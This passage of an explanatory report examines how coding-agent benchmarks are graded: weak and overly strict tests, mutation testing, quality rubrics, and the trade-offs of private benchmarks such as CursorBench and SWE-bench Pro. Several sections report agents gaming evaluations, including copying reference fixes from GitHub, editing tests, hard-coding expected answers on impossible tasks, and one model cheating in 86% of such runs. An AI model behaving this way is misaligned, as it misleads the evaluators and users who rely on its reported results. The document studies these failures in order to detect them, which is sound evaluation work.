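For three items at €1.06, the left side is 2 with the reference fix and 12 with the fake. If the last digits of prices are random, the old calculation breaks this rule on about 30% of three-line invoices. The chance that twenty random invoices all miss the fault is less than one in a thousand. The evaluator should generate the inputs once and reuse them so every agent gets the same test.

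The source of the rule matters because a rule taken from faulty code can repeat the code's fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) examined 500 model-written tests and found that documentation stated the property in 78% of cases and code in 14%.

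The evaluator can also **compare outputs with the reference fix** on the same random inputs. This needs no stated rule, but it treats every decision the original developer made as a requirement. For example, the tax on a net amount of €3.05 is 30.5 cents. The reference fix rounds this up to 31, while Python's `round` gives 30 because it rounds exact halves to the nearest even number. The request doesn't mention half cents, but the old code rounded them up, so the company may object to the change and the evaluator has to ask.

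| Version | Two old tests | Three lines at €1.06 | Random invoices, half-cent rule | Always matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fix | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Hard-coded answer | Pass | Fail (€3.51) | Fail | No |
| Fractions dropped | Pass | Fail (€3.49) | Fail | No |
| Exact halves rounded to even | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |

Harmless differences like the one in the last row are common. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 29.6% of passing changes behaved differently from the reference fix, but that only 28.6% of the differing changes inspected by hand were certainly wrong. A mismatch is therefore reason to read the change, but not enough to fail it automatically.

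### Planting faults to test the tests

Deleting `+ 5` from the reference fix produces the version that drops fractions. **Mutation testing** makes many small changes like this and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. A mutant that survives, meaning it passes every test, suggests a gap in the tests. The mutant without `+ 5` survives the two old tests but not the new ones.

Changing the 5 to a 4 affects only exact half cents, so the resulting mutant passes every check except the comparison with the reference. If the company doesn't care about half cents, the tests don't need to catch it. Other mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could reject them. Someone has to decide which surviving mutants matter before writing tests to reject them.

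Li and colleagues planted faults in the reference fixes of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used 32 predefined kinds of edit, such as reversing a condition, and also asked GPT-5-mini for plausible but slightly wrong versions. In 385 tasks (77%), at least one faulty version passed the original tests. GPT-5-mini's versions passed in 380 tasks and the predefined edits in only 50, so the predefined edits alone would have missed most of the gaps in the tests.

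In a sample of 77 tasks with survivors, the most common reason for survival was that the tests covered too few inputs (56%). Other tests ran only one of the code paths the fix changed (19%) or checked the result too loosely (17%). Li and colleagues then generated tests that the reference fix passed and at least one survivor failed. They obtained usable tests for 211 tasks, and the solve rates of ten leading agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. The other 174 tasks with survivors got no new test, perhaps because some of those survivors were harmless.

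### How stronger tests changed public scores

In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), an early study of weak tests in SWE-bench, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues read 251 passing changes by an agent running on GPT-4. In 82 cases, the issue or its comments contained the solution. In another 78, the change passed weak tests but was wrong, incomplete or in a different place from the original fix. Removing both groups lowered the solve rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

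Weak tests explain less than half of that fall. The calculation also removed the leaked solutions, which may well have been correct, and 35 changes whose logs didn't confirm a pass. Removing only the 78 changes attributed to weak tests would have left a solve rate of about 9%.

*UTBoost* (2025) went further by adding model-written tests and correcting the program that reads test results. This exposed 169 wrongly accepted changes on SWE-bench Verified and changed 11 of 45 ranks.

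Yu and colleagues, whose tests rejected a fifth of passing changes, developed those tests in two stages. First, a model wrote extra tests, and a program identified lines affected by the fix that no test had run, so the model could cover them. The model then wrote incorrect solutions that passed the original tests, and added tests to reject them.

In one Django task, the program has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 submissions passed even though they didn't convert other types of value to text. The new test uses a number as the password, and those submissions fail it.

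With the stronger tests, the top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The 30 agents lost 14.6 points on average. Changes in rank among agents this close together are weak evidence, as Dong et al. found, but the drop in scores is large enough to take seriously.

The initial extra tests exposed wrongly accepted changes in 190 tasks. Covering more lines raised this to 198, and the deliberately wrong solutions raised it to 251. A team with little time should therefore write plausible wrong solutions before trying to raise coverage. The whole process cost about $5 for each task whose tests it improved.

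### When the added tests are wrong

Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that those for 53 tasks depended on details of the reference fix. They revised or removed those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 53 in 500 is the share of tasks with faulty new tests, not the share of correct changes that the tests reject.

The 53 tasks whose tests needed repair make up 11% of the tasks but account for about 23% of the rejected changes. Leaving them out reduces the number of rejections from 2,184 to 1,683 and the average loss from 14.6 points to 11.2. Any mistakes left in those repairs would make agents look worse than they are.

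Li and colleagues filtered their tests automatically. They rewrote each reference fix without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or swapping the two sides of a comparison, and discarded any test that then failed. Their stricter filter may partly explain why scores fell less than in the study by Yu and colleagues. But the rewritten fixes keep the original design, so a test could pass the filter and still reject a fix with a different design.

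A solution written by someone who has never seen the reference fix is a better control. When Dan and colleagues edited a request, a second engineer implemented it from the text alone, and the edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review, which also included judging every suspected fault. A small company could have another engineer do the same for the tasks whose tests it has changed most. One solution can reveal an overly strict test, but it can't prove that the tests accept every correct design.

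Agents' earlier attempts can also serve as controls, and they take less work to collect than solutions written for the purpose. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates a set of tests by running it on groups of correct and incorrect changes for the same issue. A private suite can do the same with past attempts once engineers have judged which are correct. It also makes sense to report scores under both the old and the new tests, and to read the changes that pass one set but fail the other.

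### Tests that adapt to each submission

The feature tasks in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* don't have to state the names that fixed tests require. An expert writes testing instructions that the coding agent never sees, and a second agent follows them to write tests that fit each submission.

To calibrate a task, Snorkel AI runs the testing agent three times on the reference fix and three times on unchanged code. It keeps the task only if all six verdicts are right. Three runs can easily miss an occasional wrong verdict. The calibration also includes no plausible wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how often the testing agent would accept one. Because two coding agents face different tests, part of the gap between their scores may come from the tests.

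*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition that keeps the tests but lets a model adjust either them or the submitted program until the names match. Adjusting the tests seems safer, because a model that edits the program might fix one of the agent's mistakes. Open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the benchmark's 150 tasks.

FrontierCode requires control patches for every task. The task's author tries to pass with a lazy or dishonest solution, then writes a valid solution unlike the original, and then four solutions meant to earn different scores. The agent's own tests must also fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the original problem. Lu, Pan and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but describe it in one place as a lower rate of false accepts and in another as fewer false accepts and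 false rejects.

### Rubrics that ask whether a maintainer would merge the change

FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench also grade quality, using lists of conditions called rubrics. Including quality lowers scores considerably. On Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 passed the behavioural tests in 61.8% of runs, but only 39.3% of runs both passed the tests and met the quality conditions.

Rubrics are particularly useful for refactoring, which should not change how the program behaves. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues found that models would have passed 60% to 80% of refactoring tasks on tests alone. The models scored about 15 to 40 points lower on the rubrics, often because they had left old code behind. A suite with many refactoring tasks, like Meta's Harvest, would probably miss such faults.

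A rubric can be too strict in the same way as a test. One FrontierCode task asks for a new function to print warnings throughout the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the change failed a blocking condition and scored zero. The maintainer had a sound reason for the condition, since the two methods might later print to different places. Still, a team should make such a preference a blocking condition only if the request or the existing code makes it clear.

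Raghavendra and colleagues reduce this risk by having three experts review every rubric and removing any condition that at least two of them consider invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

### Why no test detects a copied fix

Stronger tests catch faked and partial solutions, but they can't detect a copied reference fix, which is correct and so passes every correct test. Evaluators need to seal the sandbox to prevent copying and read trajectories to detect it. Stronger tests may even increase the advantage of copying, because the reference fix handles difficult cases that an agent working alone could miss.

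Adaptive tests have the same limit. At the launch of Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI removed 26 tasks from one score after detecting cheating such as GitHub searches. On SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%), close to the three quarters estimated from Jain's figures.

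### Tasks that make copying fail

An evaluator can detect copying by changing the task instead of the tests, for example by altering the requirement so that the known fix becomes wrong. In the invoice task, the new requirement could be to always round tax down. Three items at €1.06 should then come to €3.49, but the original fix returns €3.50 and fails. The evaluator writes a new reference fix and keeps the original as a control patch that must fail. *LastingBench* (2025) applies the same idea to reading questions by rewriting the passage so that a remembered answer is wrong.

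This catches an agent that copies the original without thinking, whether from memory or a repository, but not one that copies it and then corrects the rounding. The alteration should therefore affect the central logic of the fix.

A newly written task has no earlier fix for an agent to copy. An organisation could take a request that nobody has started, have an engineer write the solution for the benchmark, and keep that solution out of the main repository. This protection ends once someone implements the request there. Vrdoljak and colleagues watch the public projects for changes that overlap with their reference fixes, and the organisation would need to watch its own repository in the same way.

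An **impossible task** has tests that contradict the request, so an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates such tasks by changing one expected result or by adding a second check that conflicts with the first. The experimenters confirm that a task is impossible by checking that both the original fix and an empty change fail its tests. On SWE-bench, this check removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed expected result.

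The agents could see the tests but had been instructed to follow the request and leave the tests alone. When the experimenters changed one expected result, GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the tested input and returned the expected answer, as the fake invoice function did. When the experimenters hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero.

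Cheating rates vary widely among newer models. In experiments from September and October 2026, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs on impossible tasks, without editing the test file. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 didn't cheat in any of their 240 runs, and told the user about the contradictory test in 238 of them.

In a private suite with hidden tests, a pass on an impossible task suggests that the agent has read the tests or interfered with the grading. It can't show that the agent found the reference fix, because that fix also fails the tests. A few impossible tasks, excluded from the solve rate, can therefore help detect leaked tests, while altered and newly written tasks guard against copied fixes.

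## Published scores from code that outsiders cannot see: CursorBench, SWE-Bench Pro's commercial tasks and Real-SWE

Cursor's CursorBench, the commercial part of Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro and the benchmark in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) all use private code, so outside readers have to accept the scores without being able to inspect the tasks. A team that builds a private suite to choose its own tools doesn't have this problem, because it can open any task and check it.

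| | CursorBench 4.1 | SWE-bench Pro, commercial set | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the code | Cursor's own codebase and other controlled sources | 18 private startup repositories | Company codebases under licence |
| Number of tasks | Not published | 276 | 10 |
| Requests | Short and often vague | Detailed, with explicit requirements | Describe the change but leave details in the code |
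| Top score | 65.4% | 17.8% (2025) | 38.8% (September 2026) |
| Owner's own model in the ranking | Yes | No | No |

### CursorBench: vague requests and agents as graders

Cursor's engineers use the company's agent to build Cursor itself. A feature called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the agent request that produced it, which gives the company pairs of real requests and accepted solutions. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain explains that many tasks come from Cursor's internal codebase to reduce the risk that models saw them in training.

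The requests keep the short, ambiguous wording that developers use. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article promoting Claude Fable 5, describes one that consists of an error trace and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong module, which tests whether the model challenges that assumption. Many changes could satisfy such requests, and fixed tests would reject too many of them, so Cursor uses agents as graders. Jain calls this grading reliable but gives no error rate.

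Cursor also compares the suite with live use. It tracks several indirect measures of how well agents serve developers, and runs controlled experiments on real traffic. In one, it removed the tool that searches code by meaning and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large codebases. Live measurements can catch an agent whose work satisfies the graders but annoys developers. According to Jain, CursorBench ranks models more consistently with these measurements than public benchmarks do, and separates the leading models more clearly. Few companies have enough users to make this comparison. But Cursor collects both sets of numbers itself, and its users may not resemble another company's developers.

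### What a new version does to the scores

Cursor refreshes the suite every few months. Version 3.0 covered editing, refactoring and bug fixing. Version 3.1 added planning, code review, bug finding and questions about a codebase, and 3.2 added instruction following and advanced tool use. Version 4.0 added long tasks, such as investigations and managing jobs. The current version, 4.1, changes the instruction-following tasks and gives agents more time.

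Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads CursorBench version 4.1 with 65.4%, at an average cost of $10.67 per task. Among the top models, costs vary far more than scores. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting scored 61.3% for $48.11 per task, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 61.4% for $8.09. Cursor warns that small differences in score may not be statistically meaningful.

The older scores for version 3.2 below come from a social media post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026).

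| Model and effort setting | Version 3.2 (%) | Version 4.0 (%) | Version 4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 70.8 | 41.4 | 44.3 |
| Opus 5, max | 70.0 | 46.6 | Not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2 | 41.7 | 40.9 |

Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell even further. It scored 63.2% on an earlier version of CursorBench, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and 27.7% on version 4.0. The scores fell because the tasks had changed. A CursorBench score means little without its version number, and a buyer can compare two models only if Cursor has run both on the same version.

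Even the smaller revision from 4.0 to 4.1 raised some models' scores and lowered others. Averaged over the effort settings that appear in both tables, the two Grok models and Gemini 4 Argon gained about 1.3 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost 3.4. The longer time limit and the modified tasks may each have helped some models more than others, and chance probably contributed. Only Cursor has the data to separate these explanations.

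### When the owner of the test sells one of the models

Cursor has a financial interest in those changes. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build in early December.

A week after the purchase, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted Grok 4.6's first place on CursorBench 3.2. Grok 4.6 led Fable 5 by 0.3 points, and Cursor says differences that small may mean nothing. Cursor also quotes Grok 4.7's CursorBench score when it advertises that model.

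The results don't suggest that Cursor arranges for its own models to win. Grok 4.6 ranked behind Opus 5 in version 4.0, and the best Grok entry in version 4.1 is 22nd of 53. But a benchmark's owner can favour a model less obviously, even without meaning to, through its choice of tasks, time limits or grading instructions.

Keeping a test's code from rival companies doesn't stop its owner from training on it. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses in a footnote that an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase accidentally entered the model's training data. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unclear size on CursorBench, so Cursor left its score out of the announcement. Cursor removed the snapshot from the data for future models, but any model built on Grok 4.5 could keep the advantage, because later training doesn't reliably erase what a model has learned.

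Grok 4.5 also learned from trillions of tokens (small pieces of text) of data on how Cursor's users and agents work. This could help a model interpret the brief requests that CursorBench uses. That would benefit Cursor's customers, but the improvement may carry over less well to teams that use another harness.

Anthropic calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major model alongside its own. Anthropic had an incentive to praise Cursor, since the same article celebrates Fable 5's then-record score of 72.9%. Fable 5 did so well that Cursor's staff suspected cheating, so they read its reasoning on the hardest tasks and found what they considered real solutions. That check is useful, but Anthropic doesn't say how many runs they read or how they chose them. For SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, Jain reported how many trajectories the auditor examined and what share contained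 retrieved fixes.

The CursorBench 4.1 table includes no GPT-6 model, so buyers can't use it to compare OpenAI's newest models with the rest. In August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, but it reversed that decision on 2 December. Cursor doesn't explain the gap, which may have nothing to do with the dispute.

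Epoch AI's website also lists CursorBench scores. Epoch AI takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they are not a second measurement.

### SWE-bench Pro's commercial and held-out tasks

Scale AI published part of its benchmark and kept two parts private. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 731 public tasks from 11 open-source repositories, 858 held-out tasks from 12 other open-source repositories, and 276 commercial tasks from 18 private repositories. According to the abstract, the private repositories came from partnerships with early-stage startups. A later passage also lists companies that Scale had acquired and startups that its employees had founded as sources.

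At release, every model in both comparisons did worse on the commercial tasks:

| Model | Public tasks (%) | Commercial tasks (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3 | 14.9 | −8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | −4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 9.1 | −8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5 | 10.1 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 3.6 | −1.3 |

If the tasks are independent, GPT-5's loss is about three times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Opus's 2.9-point lead over GPT-5 on the commercial tasks is much less certain, because it amounts to eight of 276 tasks. Tasks from the same repository also tend to be alike, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

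Deng and colleagues attribute the lower commercial scores to the complexity of company codebases. Models may also have learned some of the public projects' code in training. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing projects under licences such as the GPL, which they expected to deter AI companies from using the code, but OpenAI later found some signs of memorisation in the public tasks. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, because the commercial tasks differ from the public ones in secrecy and in the kind of software.

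The held-out tasks could help explain a lower score on the commercial tasks, because they come from the same kind of project as the public tasks but Scale hasn't released them. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, its developer may have tuned or trained it on the published set. If it does equally well on both but worse on the commercial tasks, the difference in software is the more likely cause. This comparison can't rule out that a model learned the answers, though, because the original fixes for the held-out tasks are also on the web.

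Deng and colleagues saved the held-out set for later checks and reported no scores on it at release. They planned to add commercial results to their leaderboard. The gap they measured in 2025 is a poor guide to current models, because scores on the public tasks have risen so much since then.

### What ten tasks can support

Specific Labs licenses production codebases and gives agents access to the services each task needs. In one task, a billing service is issuing every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside service that calculates tax from the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are always exempt. The agent has to apply these rules, report any address the tax service rejects while still letting the invoice go through, and file each settled sale with the tax service.

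This is much closer to ordinary company work than the rounding error in the earlier invoice example. It also gives a grader many more details to get wrong. Specific Labs requires that agents be able to find every tested behaviour in the request or work it out from what they can access. The rule is sensible, but outsiders can't check how well the ten tasks follow it.

Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task eight times, for 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first, succeeding in 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 27 (33.8%), and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 13 (16.2%).

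These scores are less precise if the eight attempts at a task tend to have similar results. If all 80 runs were independent, the 95% margin on Fable's score would be about 11 points either way. If every attempt at a task had the same result, Fable would have only ten independent results, and the margin would be about 30 points. The true margin is somewhere in between. As with InstaLILY's suite, more attempts can't make up for having few tasks.

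Fable's lead over Astra is only four runs, equal to half the attempts at one task, so it is weak evidence that Fable is better. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is 18 runs, but three tasks could account for all of them. Every combination succeeded in fewer than 40% of its runs, which is a more useful result because, if the grading is sound, it shows that current agents still often fail at work like this.

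### The argument over secrecy

The strongest reason to keep tasks secret is to avoid contamination, since published tasks can end up in later training data. Private codebases also contain work that public benchmarks tend to lack, such as handling company-specific tax rules or moving customers from one system to another. Jain argues that public benchmarks focus too much on fixing bugs.

Keeping tasks private hides their faults as well as their answers. Scale's staff reviewed the tests for SWE-bench Pro, ran them three times and added detailed requirements to the requests. OpenAI still judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken, which it could do only because it could read them. Scale describes the same process for its commercial tasks, so those probably have similar faults, but outsiders cannot count them.

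This matters more when a company publishes scores from its private suite to persuade buyers than when it uses them only for its own decisions and bears the consequences of any errors itself. Ganhotra gives three examples from product launches. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark, with no results for other companies' models and no description of the tasks. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal evaluation, and Cursor promoted Composer 2.5 with CursorBench.

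Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", including for private benchmarks. Each score should come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, how the owner limited leaks and how much uncertainty remains. The owner should also publish a separate score for any subset of cleaner tasks.

An owner could meet most of these demands without revealing its code. It could publish the number of tasks, its reasons for removing any, how often the graders disagreed with people, and how many runs contained retrieved fixes. Publishing the unstated names that the tests require might give away part of a solution, but the owner could report how many tasks require them.

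The owner writes the audit trail, so outsiders still have to trust the owner. The trail's main advantage is that it replaces a general assurance of quality with specific claims, which former employees, auditors or later data may contradict. Cursor's disclosure about Grok 4.5 is a good example of what such a record should include.

### WorkBuddy Bench: publishing everything

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) criticises closed benchmarks such as CursorBench because outsiders can't rule out that the owner chose tasks that favour its own agent, or check whether the tasks resemble work outside the owner's user base. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, therefore released its prompts, sandboxes, tests, grading software and reference solutions.

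The benchmark has 80 coding tasks. Thirty-four come from real commits in open-source projects, and in the rest, agents rebuild existing programs or work on invented ones. The team rewrote each request as a short, informal message, as if from a developer or product manager, for example, and left out the cause of the problem. An agent that searches the web for the wording shouldn't find the original issue or pull request.

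Rewriting the request blocks only one route to the answer. An agent can still recognise the project from its code and look for later commits, as agents did in Jain's audit. An agent with web access could also find the benchmark itself, because Tencent has published the reference solutions. Open tasks therefore need a sealed sandbox at least as much as private ones do.

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* acknowledges that models may have trained on the original commits and may later train on the released tasks. The team plans to replace tasks periodically and can add marker strings to help detect training on them. These measures limit the harm from such training, but they can't make the commits or released tasks secret again.

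Publication makes other weaknesses easier to find. The team accepts a task if the untouched starting files score up to 0.3 out of 1, so an agent could get partial credit for doing nothing. Anyone can rerun the tasks to see where this happens. But Tencent chose the mix of tasks to match its internal data on what users ask for. It hasn't released that data, so outsiders can't check whether the mix is realistic.

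### Opening part of a private benchmark

**Releasing a sample** lets outsiders check the quality of some tasks while the rest stay secret. Specific Labs published the full text of its tax request, and Toptal released 24 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks. A sample is good evidence about the hidden tasks only if the owner chose it at random, because otherwise the owner could have picked the best tasks.

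Even a fairly small random sample can reveal a serious problem. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks and the owner releases 20. If 30 of the 100 are broken, the chance that all 20 released tasks are sound is less than one in a thousand. If 12 are broken, the chance is about 6%. A clean sample can therefore rule out faults as common as those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, but not less common ones. This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every broken task, and OpenAI's two reviews suggest they won't.

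A benchmark's owner can keep every task secret by running outsiders' agents itself. For *SWE-bench-secret*, a 2024 University of Waterloo thesis, Kio built such a system with 457 tasks from three popular GitHub repositories. Researchers submit an agent without ever seeing the tasks. The system runs the agent in containers and returns results with identifying details removed.

Kio tested two agents on a smaller version and found that they did worse than on public benchmarks. As with Scale's commercial set, the secret tasks came from different projects, so they may have been harder. The source code was also public, and Kio doesn't claim that researchers couldn't identify the repositories.

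For private company code, this arrangement lets outsiders test an agent that the owner might otherwise leave out or set up badly, but they still can't see whether the tests are fair. Removing details from the results also makes it harder for them to dispute a verdict. As in Arjmandi's study, the provider of a commercial model would see the requests and code. An agent with open network access could also send them to its author, so the owner would have to restrict the agent's network access to the model alone.

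**A third-party audit** would directly check whether the tests are fair. Under a confidentiality agreement, an auditor could draw a random sample of tasks, grade control patches, rerun some of the published scores and read trajectories for signs of copying. The owner should not choose the sample. The auditor should not sell a competing model, a condition OpenAI didn't meet when it audited Scale's benchmark. For a benchmark like CursorBench, the auditor would also need to compare the grading agents with human reviewers, since rerunning a biased grader would only reproduce its bias.

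An auditor who visits once can't tell whether the owner later changes tasks that its own model fails. To guard against this, the owner could publish a cryptographic hash of the task files before testing any models. A hash is a short code computed from the files, and even a small edit changes it. The hash reveals nothing useful about the tasks, but it lets an auditor confirm later that the files haven't changed.

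**Publishing retired tasks** gives outsiders something to check without revealing the current ones. The public benchmark Terminal-Bench already drops a task when every class of model in every family of the latest generation solves it five times out of five. Its version numbers show when a change is large enough that evaluators must rerun their models. A private benchmark could follow the same rules and publish each task it removes, along with its tests and the agents' past attempts.

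If the owner retires only easy tasks, outsiders will get too favourable a view of the benchmark. Overly strict tests are most common among tasks that no agent solves, and those would never be retired. The owner should therefore also retire some tasks at random, including unsolved ones.

Publishing a retired task usually means publishing the code around it. Scale could do this for its held-out tasks, because the repositories are already public, but it says it can't legally release the commercial ones. Specific Labs would need permission from the companies that license their code to it, and Cursor would have to reveal part of its own product. For these benchmarks, a confidential audit is probably more practical than public retirement.
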